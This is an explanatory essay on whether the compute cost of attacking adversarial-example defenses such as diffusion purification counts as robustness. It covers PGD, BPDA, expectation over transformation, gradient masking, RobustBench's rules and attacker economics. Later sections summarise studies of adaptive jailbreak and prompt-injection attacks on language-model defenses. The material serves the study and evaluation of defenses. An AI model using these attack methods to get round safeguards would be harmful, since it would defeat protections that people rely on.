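# Whether the computational cost of attacking a defense counts as robustness

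## Why some defenses are expensive to attack

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can make the network give a wrong answer by changing the picture's pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and have tried for more than a decade to build classifiers that withstand such pictures.

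One family of defenses, purification, runs each picture through a generative model (a network that has learned what natural images look like) and classifies the cleaned-up result. The cleaning can take hundreds or thousands of small steps. To account for it, an attacker has to calculate backwards through all of them, and for several years this took so much memory and time that researchers mostly tested purification with weaker attacks. Purification did well against those attacks, but there is disagreement over whether the difficulty of the calculation is a form of security in its own right or an obstacle that a determined attacker can remove.

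### What the attacker may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that the model misclassifies and that is within some small distance of the original. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny color photographs in ten classes, the limit is typically 8/255, which means the attacker can raise or lower each pixel's value in each color channel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 percent.

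The limit is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model can also fix the attacker's budget, which is the compute, memory, time, money or queries they may use. Most of this research assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole defended system, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and look at the answers. The white-box assumption comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A defender may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, in which case the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the defense under test, because researchers tuned every off-the-shelf attack on older defenses.

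The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the loss, a number that is high when the classifier's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. PGD repeats one move:

new picture = project(current picture + step size × sign of the gradient)

Here "project" means moving any value that has passed the limit back to it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a limit of 8 and a step size of 2 for CIFAR-10. With these settings, if a pixel starts at 120 and its gradient is positive, the attack raises the value to 122 and then computes a new gradient for the changed picture. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would make it 130, and the projection returns it to 128. The attack changes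 all the pixels at once, so each step needs one gradient for the whole picture.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that classified 87.3 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1 percent under a single large gradient step, 50.0 percent under seven PGD steps and 45.8 percent under twenty. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so any measured figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

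### Cleaning the picture first

Mądry and colleagues got their robust accuracy from adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Purification changes the input instead of the classifier. The central example, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It uses a diffusion model, a generative network that makes pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

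DiffPure uses only part of that process. It places pictures on a time scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise) and first adds noise up to a chosen time t*. This takes a single calculation:

noisy picture = √α × input + √(1 − α) × random noise

The number α starts at 1 and falls as t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps until it reaches time 0, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 and the step length to 0.001, so purifying a picture takes 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network once. Classifying one picture took 10.56 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification.

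The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's small changes. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of adversarial and clean pictures get steadily closer as the noise increases. They also bound how far the purified picture can end up from the clean one, but this bound loosens as t* grows, because heavy noise also obscures the picture's content. The choice of t* is therefore a compromise between removing the attacker's changes and preserving the picture. Neither theorem rules out adversarial examples at the chosen t*, because the two distributions need not coincide and some adversarial pictures may survive purification.

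Energy-based purification is the other main type. An energy-based model gives each picture a single number, its energy, which is low for natural-looking pictures. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, clean a picture with a Langevin chain, which repeatedly nudges it towards lower energy and adds a little random noise, in this case 1,500 times. The method needs a long chain, since chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness and the benefit levelled off only at around 2,000. The longer a chain runs, the less its result depends on the exact starting picture, including whatever the attacker put there. Some of the picture's content is lost too, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.3 percent for the bare classifier to 84.1 percent with purification. Hill and colleagues used so many steps to purify the picture, and the difficulty for attackers is a side effect.

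Work on such defenses continues, with *NADD* (2026) and *PurSAMERE* (2026) among the recent proposals.

### Why the gradient costs so much

To run PGD against a purified classifier, the attacker needs the exact gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, taken through every step of the defense. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute it, starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying the gradient so far by the derivative of each step. That derivative depends on the step's input. For example, if a step squares its input x, the derivative is 2x, so computing it requires x. Backpropagation therefore stores all the intermediate values from the forward run until the backward run has used them.

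Storing these values is routine for a single classifier, but a purifier adds more at each step. Nie and colleagues state that the memory grows in proportion to the number of network evaluations. If one step stored a gigabyte of intermediate values, for example, DiffPure's 100 steps would need 100 gigabytes for one picture, several times what a V100 holds, and a chain of 1,500 steps would need 1.5 terabytes. Attacking an energy-based chain also requires differentiating a derivative, because each nudge is already a derivative of the energy.

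Randomness also increases the computation an attack needs. DiffPure adds different noise each time it runs, so two runs on the same picture produce slightly different results, and the gradient from one run reflects that run's noise. A change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) address this with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes the gradient for several random runs and steps in the direction of the average. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

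To find how many runs were enough, Nie and colleagues raised the number until the attack stopped getting stronger. That happened at 5 runs for the 8/255 limit and at 20 for an attack that bends the picture instead of altering pixel values, and they used 20 throughout. With 20 runs, one PGD step against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 takes 2,000 denoising steps forwards and the same 2,000 backwards. The attacker can do the runs one after another, so averaging mainly adds time, while memory use depends on the length of each run. Hill and colleagues averaged over 15 runs in their attack and used 150 to confirm each apparent success, because with few runs a picture can be misclassified by chance.

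Backpropagation through a long chain can also be numerically unstable, because it multiplies many factors together and the product can become extremely small or large. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness as the reasons earlier general-purpose attacks were ineffective against diffusion purification.

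According to Nie and colleagues, earlier researchers working on purification ran into the same memory problem and either tested only with black-box attacks or changed the evaluation to avoid the full gradient, for instance by using approximate gradients. Hill and colleagues, for example, describe differentiating through a purifier as computationally infeasible or theoretically impossible, and instead use the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the purifier normally in the forward direction, then computes the gradient at the purified picture and applies it to the original one, as if the purifier had done nothing. This is a reasonable guess because a good purifier returns a picture close to its input, and it needs no extra memory. But the gradient then leaves out the purifier, which is the part of the system that the attacker is trying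 to get past.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report that most diffusion-based purification defenses were tested on the assumption that BPDA was the strongest white-box attack available. Nie and colleagues improved on BPDA with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step, though its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, still describe approximate gradients as common practice and warn that they can make defenses look more robust than they are. They also show that gradient checkpointing, which saves some intermediate states and recomputes the rest, makes exact gradients practical.

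### No adversarial example, or one that is hard to find

A robust accuracy of 70 percent can mean that no adversarial example exists within the limit for 70 percent of the test pictures. It can also mean that adversarial examples exist for many of those pictures, but finding them takes more computation than the evaluator used. Mądry and colleagues described the aim of defense research in a single question that covers both cases, asking for a model with no adversarial examples, or at least none that an attacker can find easily.

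*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) quantifies the difference. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker always picks the worst change that the limit allows. Researchers measure the average loss under the changes that one particular attack finds, which can only be equal or lower. The gap is the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Accuracy has a similar gap. If adversarial examples exist for 60 out of 100 pictures and the attack finds them for only 30, measured robust accuracy is 70 percent while true robust accuracy is 40 percent, and the measurement alone doesn't show the difference. Finding the worst allowed change exactly would give the true values, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this is usually intractable.

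Many of the known causes of such a gap are called gradient masking. A defense masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design masks gradients. Some contain an operation without a usable derivative, some behave randomly at test time, and some run a network so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, were early purifiers, and PixelDefend's robust accuracy fell to 9 percent. Carlini and colleagues explain in a later guide that masking can stop a gradient-based attack without shrinking the space of adversarial changes.

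An attacker who lacks the computing power to calculate a defense's gradient has to use a substitute, much as if the gradient were useless. The gradient still exists, and it may well point towards an adversarial example. More computing power would directly help this attacker, but it would not help one whose gradient is zero because the defense rounds its input.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that telling real robustness from gradient masking is not trivial. The usual check compares white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows more and should do better, so if the black-box attack succeeds more often, something is wrong with the gradients. DiffPure passed this check. On CIFAR-10 it kept 85.42 percent robust accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box method, and 70.64 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks. Nie and colleagues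 took this as direct evidence that gradient masking did not explain their results.

The check is weaker than it looks for a randomized defense like DiffPure. Carlini and colleagues observe that randomized models are the most common type on which gradient-free attacks fail, so Square Attack may do poorly because of DiffPure's noise more than its robustness. The white-box results in the comparison also relied on adjoint gradients, which took so much computation that Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 test images. Later attacks with better gradients lowered the 70.64 percent figure considerably.

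Researchers disagree about how much credit a defense deserves for being computationally expensive to attack. Some say computational cost never counts, because an evaluation should assume what Carlini and colleagues call an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends whatever time the best attack takes. Others say it always counts, because real attackers have limited budgets and fewer of them will carry out an attack that needs more computation. A third group says it counts only when someone has proved the attacker's problem hard, or when the computation an attacker needs grows much faster than the defender's. This standard comes from cryptography, and *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and Mahloujifar, 2019) shows that it can be met for at least one learning task.

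## The case that cost is not robustness

On the strictest view, a defense is robust if no adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. The amount of computation needed to find one does not affect whether it exists, so a defense gets no credit for making the search harder. Carlini and colleagues gave most of this reasoning in their 2019 guide for researchers who test defenses.

### Every attack has to fail

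Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defense is effective only if no attack can get past it. An evaluator can't try every attack, so the evidence for robustness is a record of failed attempts. The value of that record depends on how hard the evaluator tried, since an attack that fails after ten PGD steps might have succeeded after fifty.

More computation can greatly lower a defense's measured robustness. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One defense kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture made the output jump and the ordinary gradient was useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, or two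 million copies per picture. Robust accuracy fell from 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent. An evaluator without the computation for two million copies might have reported 50 percent, even though the adversarial examples existed.

A defense can make attacks harder without removing any adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines a defense that takes the classifier's first answer, adjusts the picture to make the classifier more confident in that answer, and then classifies it again. Raising the confidence almost never changes the answer, so the defended system has practically the same adversarial examples as the bare classifier but takes eight times as long to run. Its designers had reported 79.2 percent robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6 percent, with or without the defense, using an attack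 that uses only the final label. The inflated confidence hindered the earlier attacks more than the running time did, because it left them almost no gradient to follow.

PixelDefend, one of the early purifiers, was hard to attack in large part because it was slow to run. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* describes its computational cost as "a form of obscurity". The attack in that paper estimates the gradient by running the whole defense on altered copies of the picture, and it cut accuracy from 75 percent to 10 percent. Each run included PixelDefend's own long optimization, so the attack took a lot of computation, and a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

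The same paper gives a reason to count computational cost against a defense. Before deploying a system, its owner needs to know how it can fail, which requires running the same attack an enemy would use. Adversarial training also depends on finding adversarial examples quickly, because it needs new ones throughout training. Slow attacks therefore make a system harder to test and improve. The evaluation of DiffPure on only 512 images is a mild example.

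### Three reasons to care about robustness

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial examples: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning is from human ability. The amount of computation available to an attacker matters only for the first.

Someone who wants to get spam past a filter or malware past a detector has limited money, and will give up if the attack costs more than it earns. Carlini and colleagues accept that the motive for a study should shape the test. They expect a study of a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model to look very different from a worst-case study of a self-driving car's vision. In their checklist, they also ask that a security defense's threat model realistically represent some adversary. They doubt, for example, that many real attackers have a financial motive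 for harming self-driving cars.

In a worst-case test, the attacker is a tool for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately may find it. Once the system is in use, an unlucky combination of light, dust and camera noise could cause the same failure without any computation. The computation needed to differentiate through a purifier slows the evaluator's search for the failure but doesn't make the failure any less frequent in use.

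This argument is stronger when the attack fails than when it succeeds. If a powerful attacker finds no adversarial examples, the model is unlikely to encounter one by chance. An expensive attack that does find one shows that a failure exists, but the failure may be so rare that no camera ever records it.

The amount of computation an attacker uses also doesn't matter when researchers compare machines with people. If a person recognizes an altered image as a truck and a classifier calls it a cat, the two differ, however long the attacker spent finding the alteration. The comparison is imperfect because people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have limited time, as Carlini and colleagues note.

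Carlini and colleagues nevertheless apply the "infinitely thorough" adversary to all three purposes, because each requires some idea of a defense's maximum vulnerability. For stopping a real attacker, this is cautious but not strictly necessary, since a defender who knows who the attackers are may not need to plan for the maximum. The adversary they imagine spends unlimited time developing the best attack, which is largely human work that someone does once. This leaves open how much computation the attacker may then spend on each picture. In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini treats worst-case attacks and practical attacks as separate research aims and asks for more work on practical systems.

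### Whether a defense works and how hard it is to break

The clearest recent statement of the position concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers try to protect them against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads for a user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against these attacks, assuming an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They explain that they want to learn whether a defense is effective, which is a different question from how hard it is to break.

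"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from gradient descent, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes), automated search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original tests had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Against two of the defenses, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, whereas an adapted search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

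These results are strong evidence against relying on weak tests, but they bear less directly on computational cost. Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that covered a range of techniques, and these defenses were not designed mainly to raise the attacker's computational cost. The human competitors succeeded in every scenario, relying more on ingenuity than on computing power.

Nasr and colleagues accept computational difficulty as security only when breaking a defense would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as is true of many real mechanisms. They do not accept a defense that takes only a few days to break on graphics processors (GPUs). If a fixed budget of ordinary hardware is enough to break it, such as a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours, they see no true security in the cryptographic sense, which rests on the hardness of a mathematical problem. They give no rule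 for defenses that fall between a day on a cluster and the strength of modern encryption, such as one that would take a large cluster a year to break for each input.

### What Kerckhoffs' principle covers

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs in support of an attacker who knows the design and has enough computing power. Kerckhoffs' principle covers only the attacker's knowledge and does not mention time or money. It is the second of six requirements for a military cipher that Kerckhoffs listed in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883, and it says that the system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and devices. The correspondents still keep the key to themselves and can change it.

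The first requirement bears more directly on computational cost. A cipher must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, so one that an enemy could break only with unlimited time is acceptable.

Kerckhoffs rejected the argument, made by some authorities of his time, that a cipher is good enough if it takes three or four hours to break because orders in war need to stay secret only that long. Messages often matter for longer than a day, as when the commander of a besieged town sends information to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy has broken one message, they can also read every other message in the same key immediately. Changing the key often would help, but Kerckhoffs did not trust an army to manage that throughout a long campaign.

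This passage supports Nasr and colleagues better than the principle does. A few hours of a codebreaker's time was a modest obstacle in 1883, much as a day on a GPU cluster is now. The point about later messages applies only partly to image classifiers. Once researchers have designed an attack on a purifier, anyone can reuse the code. But the attacker still has to run it on every new picture, and purification makes each run take a lot of computation.

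Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which put cryptography on a mathematical footing, treats the enemy's knowledge and the enemy's resources as separate assumptions. It assumes throughout that the enemy knows the system, which Shannon considers pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because a defender must expect the enemy to find out eventually. Shannon proves that a cipher can withstand an enemy with unlimited time and manpower if the cipher has at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The paper also considers an enemy with limited time and manpower, and shows that two ciphers an unlimited enemy could solve equally well may differ greatly in the labor they take to solve.

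One can therefore accept Kerckhoffs' principle in full and still limit the attacker's computing budget. Assuming an unlimited attacker requires a separate argument, and Shannon's remark about the long run suggests one. Hardware gets cheaper and attacks get more efficient, so a defender should expect an attack that takes too much computation today to become practical eventually. This argument is weaker when the defense only needs to hold for a few months.

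### The admission rules of RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, and its rules exclude many of the defenses that take a lot of computation to attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) requires that a classifier generally have nonzero gradients and that it not use randomness or run an optimization loop when it classifies. DiffPure breaks the rule on randomness, and the long, noisy chain from Hill and colleagues conflicts with the rules on both randomness and loops.

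Each rule has its own rationale. Zero gradients defeat gradient-based attacks, so the evaluator has to use weaker methods or substitutes made for a single defense. Randomness adds noise to the attacker's gradient estimates, and if a model's answer varies from run to run, robust accuracy has to be redefined. The objection to optimization loops is partly about computational cost, since backpropagation through them is "very difficult or extremely expensive". Croce and colleagues add that such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. On the project page, they keep the three rules and repeat this criticism, except for defenses with concrete provable guarantees.

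A high computational cost of attack can thus keep a defense off the leaderboard. This fits the view that cost is not robustness, but Croce and colleagues wrote the rules to keep the measurements reliable, even if that meant excluding some defenses. They promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appeared for the excluded types. The leaderboard's designers also limit their own evaluation to a reasonable computational budget, within which they want results to be as accurate as possible. They will replace AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, only with something stronger that needs a similar amount of computation. To compensate, they accept outside results from attacks tailored to a particular model and report the lower figure when such an attack does better than AutoAttack.

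High scores are possible under these rules. The top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench project page, a 2024 network, has 73.71 percent robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit.

In 2022, Francesco Croce, the first author of the RobustBench paper, and colleagues re-tested nine defenses that optimize while classifying. They warn that RobustBench's rules may limit the development of robust models unnecessarily, but their results show why the rules exist. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine defenses, some of which were hundreds of times slower than the bare classifier. The slowest took 518 times as long, and its robust accuracy fell from 51.02 percent to 3.7 percent. Four of the nine made an already robust classifier weaker.

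Another of the nine defenses had been presented as infeasible to attack adaptively, partly because its gradient was too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues used an approximate gradient instead. At a limit of 2/255, robust accuracy fell from 34.5 to 5.6 percent. They still consider this type of defense promising and recommend better tests for it, but doubt that such slow classifiers are practical to deploy.

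### Testing a claim against an unlimited attacker

A standard that assumes an unlimited attack may seem impossible to apply to a heuristic defense (one without a proof), because nobody can run such an attack. Carlini and colleagues themselves require every claim of robustness to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it.

A robustness claim can be tested without limiting the attacker's computation. A single adversarial example, which takes a finite amount of computation to find, disproves the claim that an image has none within 8/255. Experiments cannot confirm that claim, but adding a compute limit does little to solve the problem. If a designer claims only that no attack using less than 100 GPU-hours will succeed, the claim still covers every attack under that limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

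The objection loses some force because Carlini and colleagues put no limit on the effort of the search, but the threat model still determines what the attacker may change. Without that restriction, an attacker could swap the picture for a different one or flip bits in the network's weights, and every defense would fail trivially. If a designer claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes has not broken the defense, no matter how much computation it used.

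With the perturbation limit in place, robust accuracy against an unlimited attacker is a definite number, at least for a classifier without randomness. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and a limit of 8 in either direction gives each value at most 17 whole-number settings. The picture therefore has at most 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits. No computer could check that many, but the number is finite, and whether the classifier gets all of them right has a definite answer.

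In practice, evaluators approach this number from above by increasing the attack effort until their estimate stops falling. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. They also recommend raising the perturbation limit until the attack succeeds on every image, because an attack that fails even with very large changes probably contains a mistake.

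When one attack stops improving, a different attack may still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defense that combines several networks trained to make different predictions. Its designers had run their attacks for only ten steps. Accuracy under PGD fell from 48 percent to 26 percent when Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, to 10 percent when they ran it for 250 steps, and to 7 percent when they repeated the attack three times on each picture. They then applied another attack to the remaining pictures, and accuracy fell to zero. That attack had not been available when the designers published their defense, so they could not have accounted for it by setting a compute budget in advance.

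Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that blocks it without being robust. Similarly, if a defense earned credit for requiring a certain number of GPU-hours to attack, its designer could try to reach that number by adding purification steps, whether or not the steps removed any adversarial examples.

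## The case that raising the attacker's cost is security

Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with a given set of tools. Buyers don't expect a safe to be impossible to open, but they pay more for one that takes longer. By the same reasoning, a purifier deserves credit for slowing attacks down, even if every adversarial example still exists.

### The work factor

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose design principles security engineers still teach, advised designers to compare the cost of getting around a mechanism, known as the work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker. Its example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, since trying them all at one guess every five seconds would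 take about 26 days. A computer that tries a million passwords per second would need less than half a second, so a designer has to know the attacker's resources to judge whether the work factor is high enough.

Saltzer and Schroeder had reservations about the principle. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* lists it separately from their eight main principles, as one of two that were familiar from physical security but applied "imperfectly" to computers. They pointed out that an attacker often can't defeat a mechanism by systematic trial and instead waits for a hardware failure or looks for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

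Attacking a purifier looks more like guessing the password, because an evaluator can count the denoising steps and multiply by the compute each one takes. But this gives the compute needed for one known attack. If someone finds a shortcut that avoids most of the steps, the real work factor is much lower than the calculated one, and the designer can't estimate how likely that is.

### When an attack pays

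The economic argument starts from an attacker who wants to make a profit:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost of the attempt

Suppose a fraudulent picture earns $2 if it gets past a classifier, and an attack succeeds half the time. The attacker makes money only if each attempt costs less than $1. If the defender raises robust accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, the attack succeeds half as often, and each attempt must cost less than 50 cents. Doubling the cost of each attempt would make the attack unprofitable in the same cases. For this attacker, robust accuracy and computational cost are interchangeable, so it would be odd to count only one of them as security.

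Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso build threat models on this basis for fraud and abuse detection, which use tabular data instead of images. They argue that the cost of an attack can matter more there than whether anyone would notice the change, and that an attacker may value some adversarial examples much more than others.

An attacker can also justify spending more on an attack that works on many victims. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarizes a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and others on software exploits. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit, which the attacker pays only once. The same would apply to an altered picture that a spammer can send to a million people. A slow defense gives more protection when every attack needs a new picture. The 2025 paper's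 main point is that small targets become worthwhile when attacks get cheaper, so a defense based on cost can fail without anyone finding a new flaw in it.

The defender has a similar calculation to make. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that how much robustness a company needs depends on how likely and how frequent attacks are, and on how much accuracy it would lose by using a robust model.

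### What real attackers do

Attackers who weigh costs will compare a gradient attack with every other way of reaching their goal. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that research on defenses mostly ignores this. They count more than fifty papers that assume the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, can visibly crop the video to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind.

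Perhaps the most common example in research on defenses is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues note that the altered signs researchers have made are far from subtle, and that a subtle one would take a lot of expertise and might not work on the deployed system. Knocking the sign over requires no machine learning and works in any lighting, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Increasing the computation needed for the subtle attack therefore doesn't make it harder to get the car to miss the sign, because the attacker can still knock it over.

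Gilmer and colleagues accept that the attacker's cost can protect an imperfect classifier. Companies often deploy statistical malware detectors that they assume a motivated attacker could fool, in settings where attackers have little financial reason to try. Such a detector may also be useful if it relies on features that take a lot of work to alter, because the attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it still functions. Faster graphics processors don't reduce that work, though they do reduce the computational cost of a gradient.

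Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) state the economic position most directly in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of a security mechanism is to raise the attacker's cost, either by requiring more resources or by making failure more painful. They want every threat model to include the costs of both attacker and defender. The designer first weighs the attacker's benefit against the cost to judge how likely an attack is, then simulates the attack to estimate the damage, and only then decides whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

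Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector to see what attackers do in practice. The detector uses image classifiers to recognize pages that imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks. Of the 100 pages, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 had cropped images and 25 had changed the styling of the company's name. The researchers conclude that the attackers are unlikely to have used gradient calculations to make these pages, though they can't prove it.

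The sample is biased toward this conclusion because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-made adversarial example could have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept the page out of the sample. But other evidence also supports the conclusion. Searches of a public database of more than 1,600 AI failure reports found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have more access than real attackers do.

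Computation may also be a small part of the resources an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the optimization behind an adversarial example takes few resources compared with the engineering needed to build a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious trace. They make a similar point with a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organizers ranked them by how many times they had queried the detectors. The winners used 320 queries, 97 percent fewer than the fourth-placed team's 9,982, but two people had spent 42 days on the attack, while the fourth team had apparently automated most of its work. The third-placed contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and 12 days. The winners spent part of their 42 days waiting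 to see what others did, so the figure overstates their labor, but the number of queries was clearly a poor guide to how much work an attack took.

Researchers rarely measure costs of this kind. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27 percent did not mention economics. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) add in slides for a conference talk that only three of the papers gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

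All this supports the economic argument in general but offers little support for purifiers. If attackers blur logos, a defense that makes gradients harder to compute hinders an attack they weren't going to use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) draws this conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions, describing most defenses against gradient attacks as expensive and of little benefit. A supporter of purification can reply that attackers use simple tricks because those still work. Once defenders have dealt with blurred logos, a gradient attack might be the easiest one left, and the amount of computation it requires would then matter. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge who can break any system, and they reserve the economic test for decisions about what to deploy.

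### Counting the attacker's computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) turn this position into a way of measuring robustness. They study jailbreaks of language models, where the usual measure is the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. That measure counts a model as broken whether it complies with a harmful request on the first attempt or the tenth, although the tenth takes ten times the effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should try to make even the easiest attack take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than expect perfect robustness. They accept the finding of Nasr and colleagues that adapted attacks break most defenses, but attribute those defenses' original high scores to incomplete accounting of computational cost.

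Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model once takes approximately

FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a short piece of text. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 trillion FLOPs, or 16 TFLOPs, to process 1,000 tokens. Calculating a gradient adds a backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total for an attack includes any second model that helps to write the prompts and a judge model that decides whether the answer is harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone can convert it into time or money for a particular machine.

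A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded (the risk) against the average number of FLOPs spent per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize each curve with two numbers:

- Compute to 50 percent risk is the average spending per request at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. If that never happens within the allowed attempts, they set the value to infinity.
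- Average efficiency is meant to capture how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount spent. Taken literally, that is an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which implies a further division by computation.

The second number, efficiency, is useful when the first is infinite. On one model, neither a gradient attack nor an attack that refines its prompts with another language model reached 50 percent success, but the refinement attack was seven times as efficient, so it is more dangerous to that model when the attacker has little compute.

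Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked them with a gradient method, the refinement method and a set of ready-made templates, using 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and 100 from another. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request, and they ran every combination with ten random seeds. The models ranked almost the same on both benchmarks.

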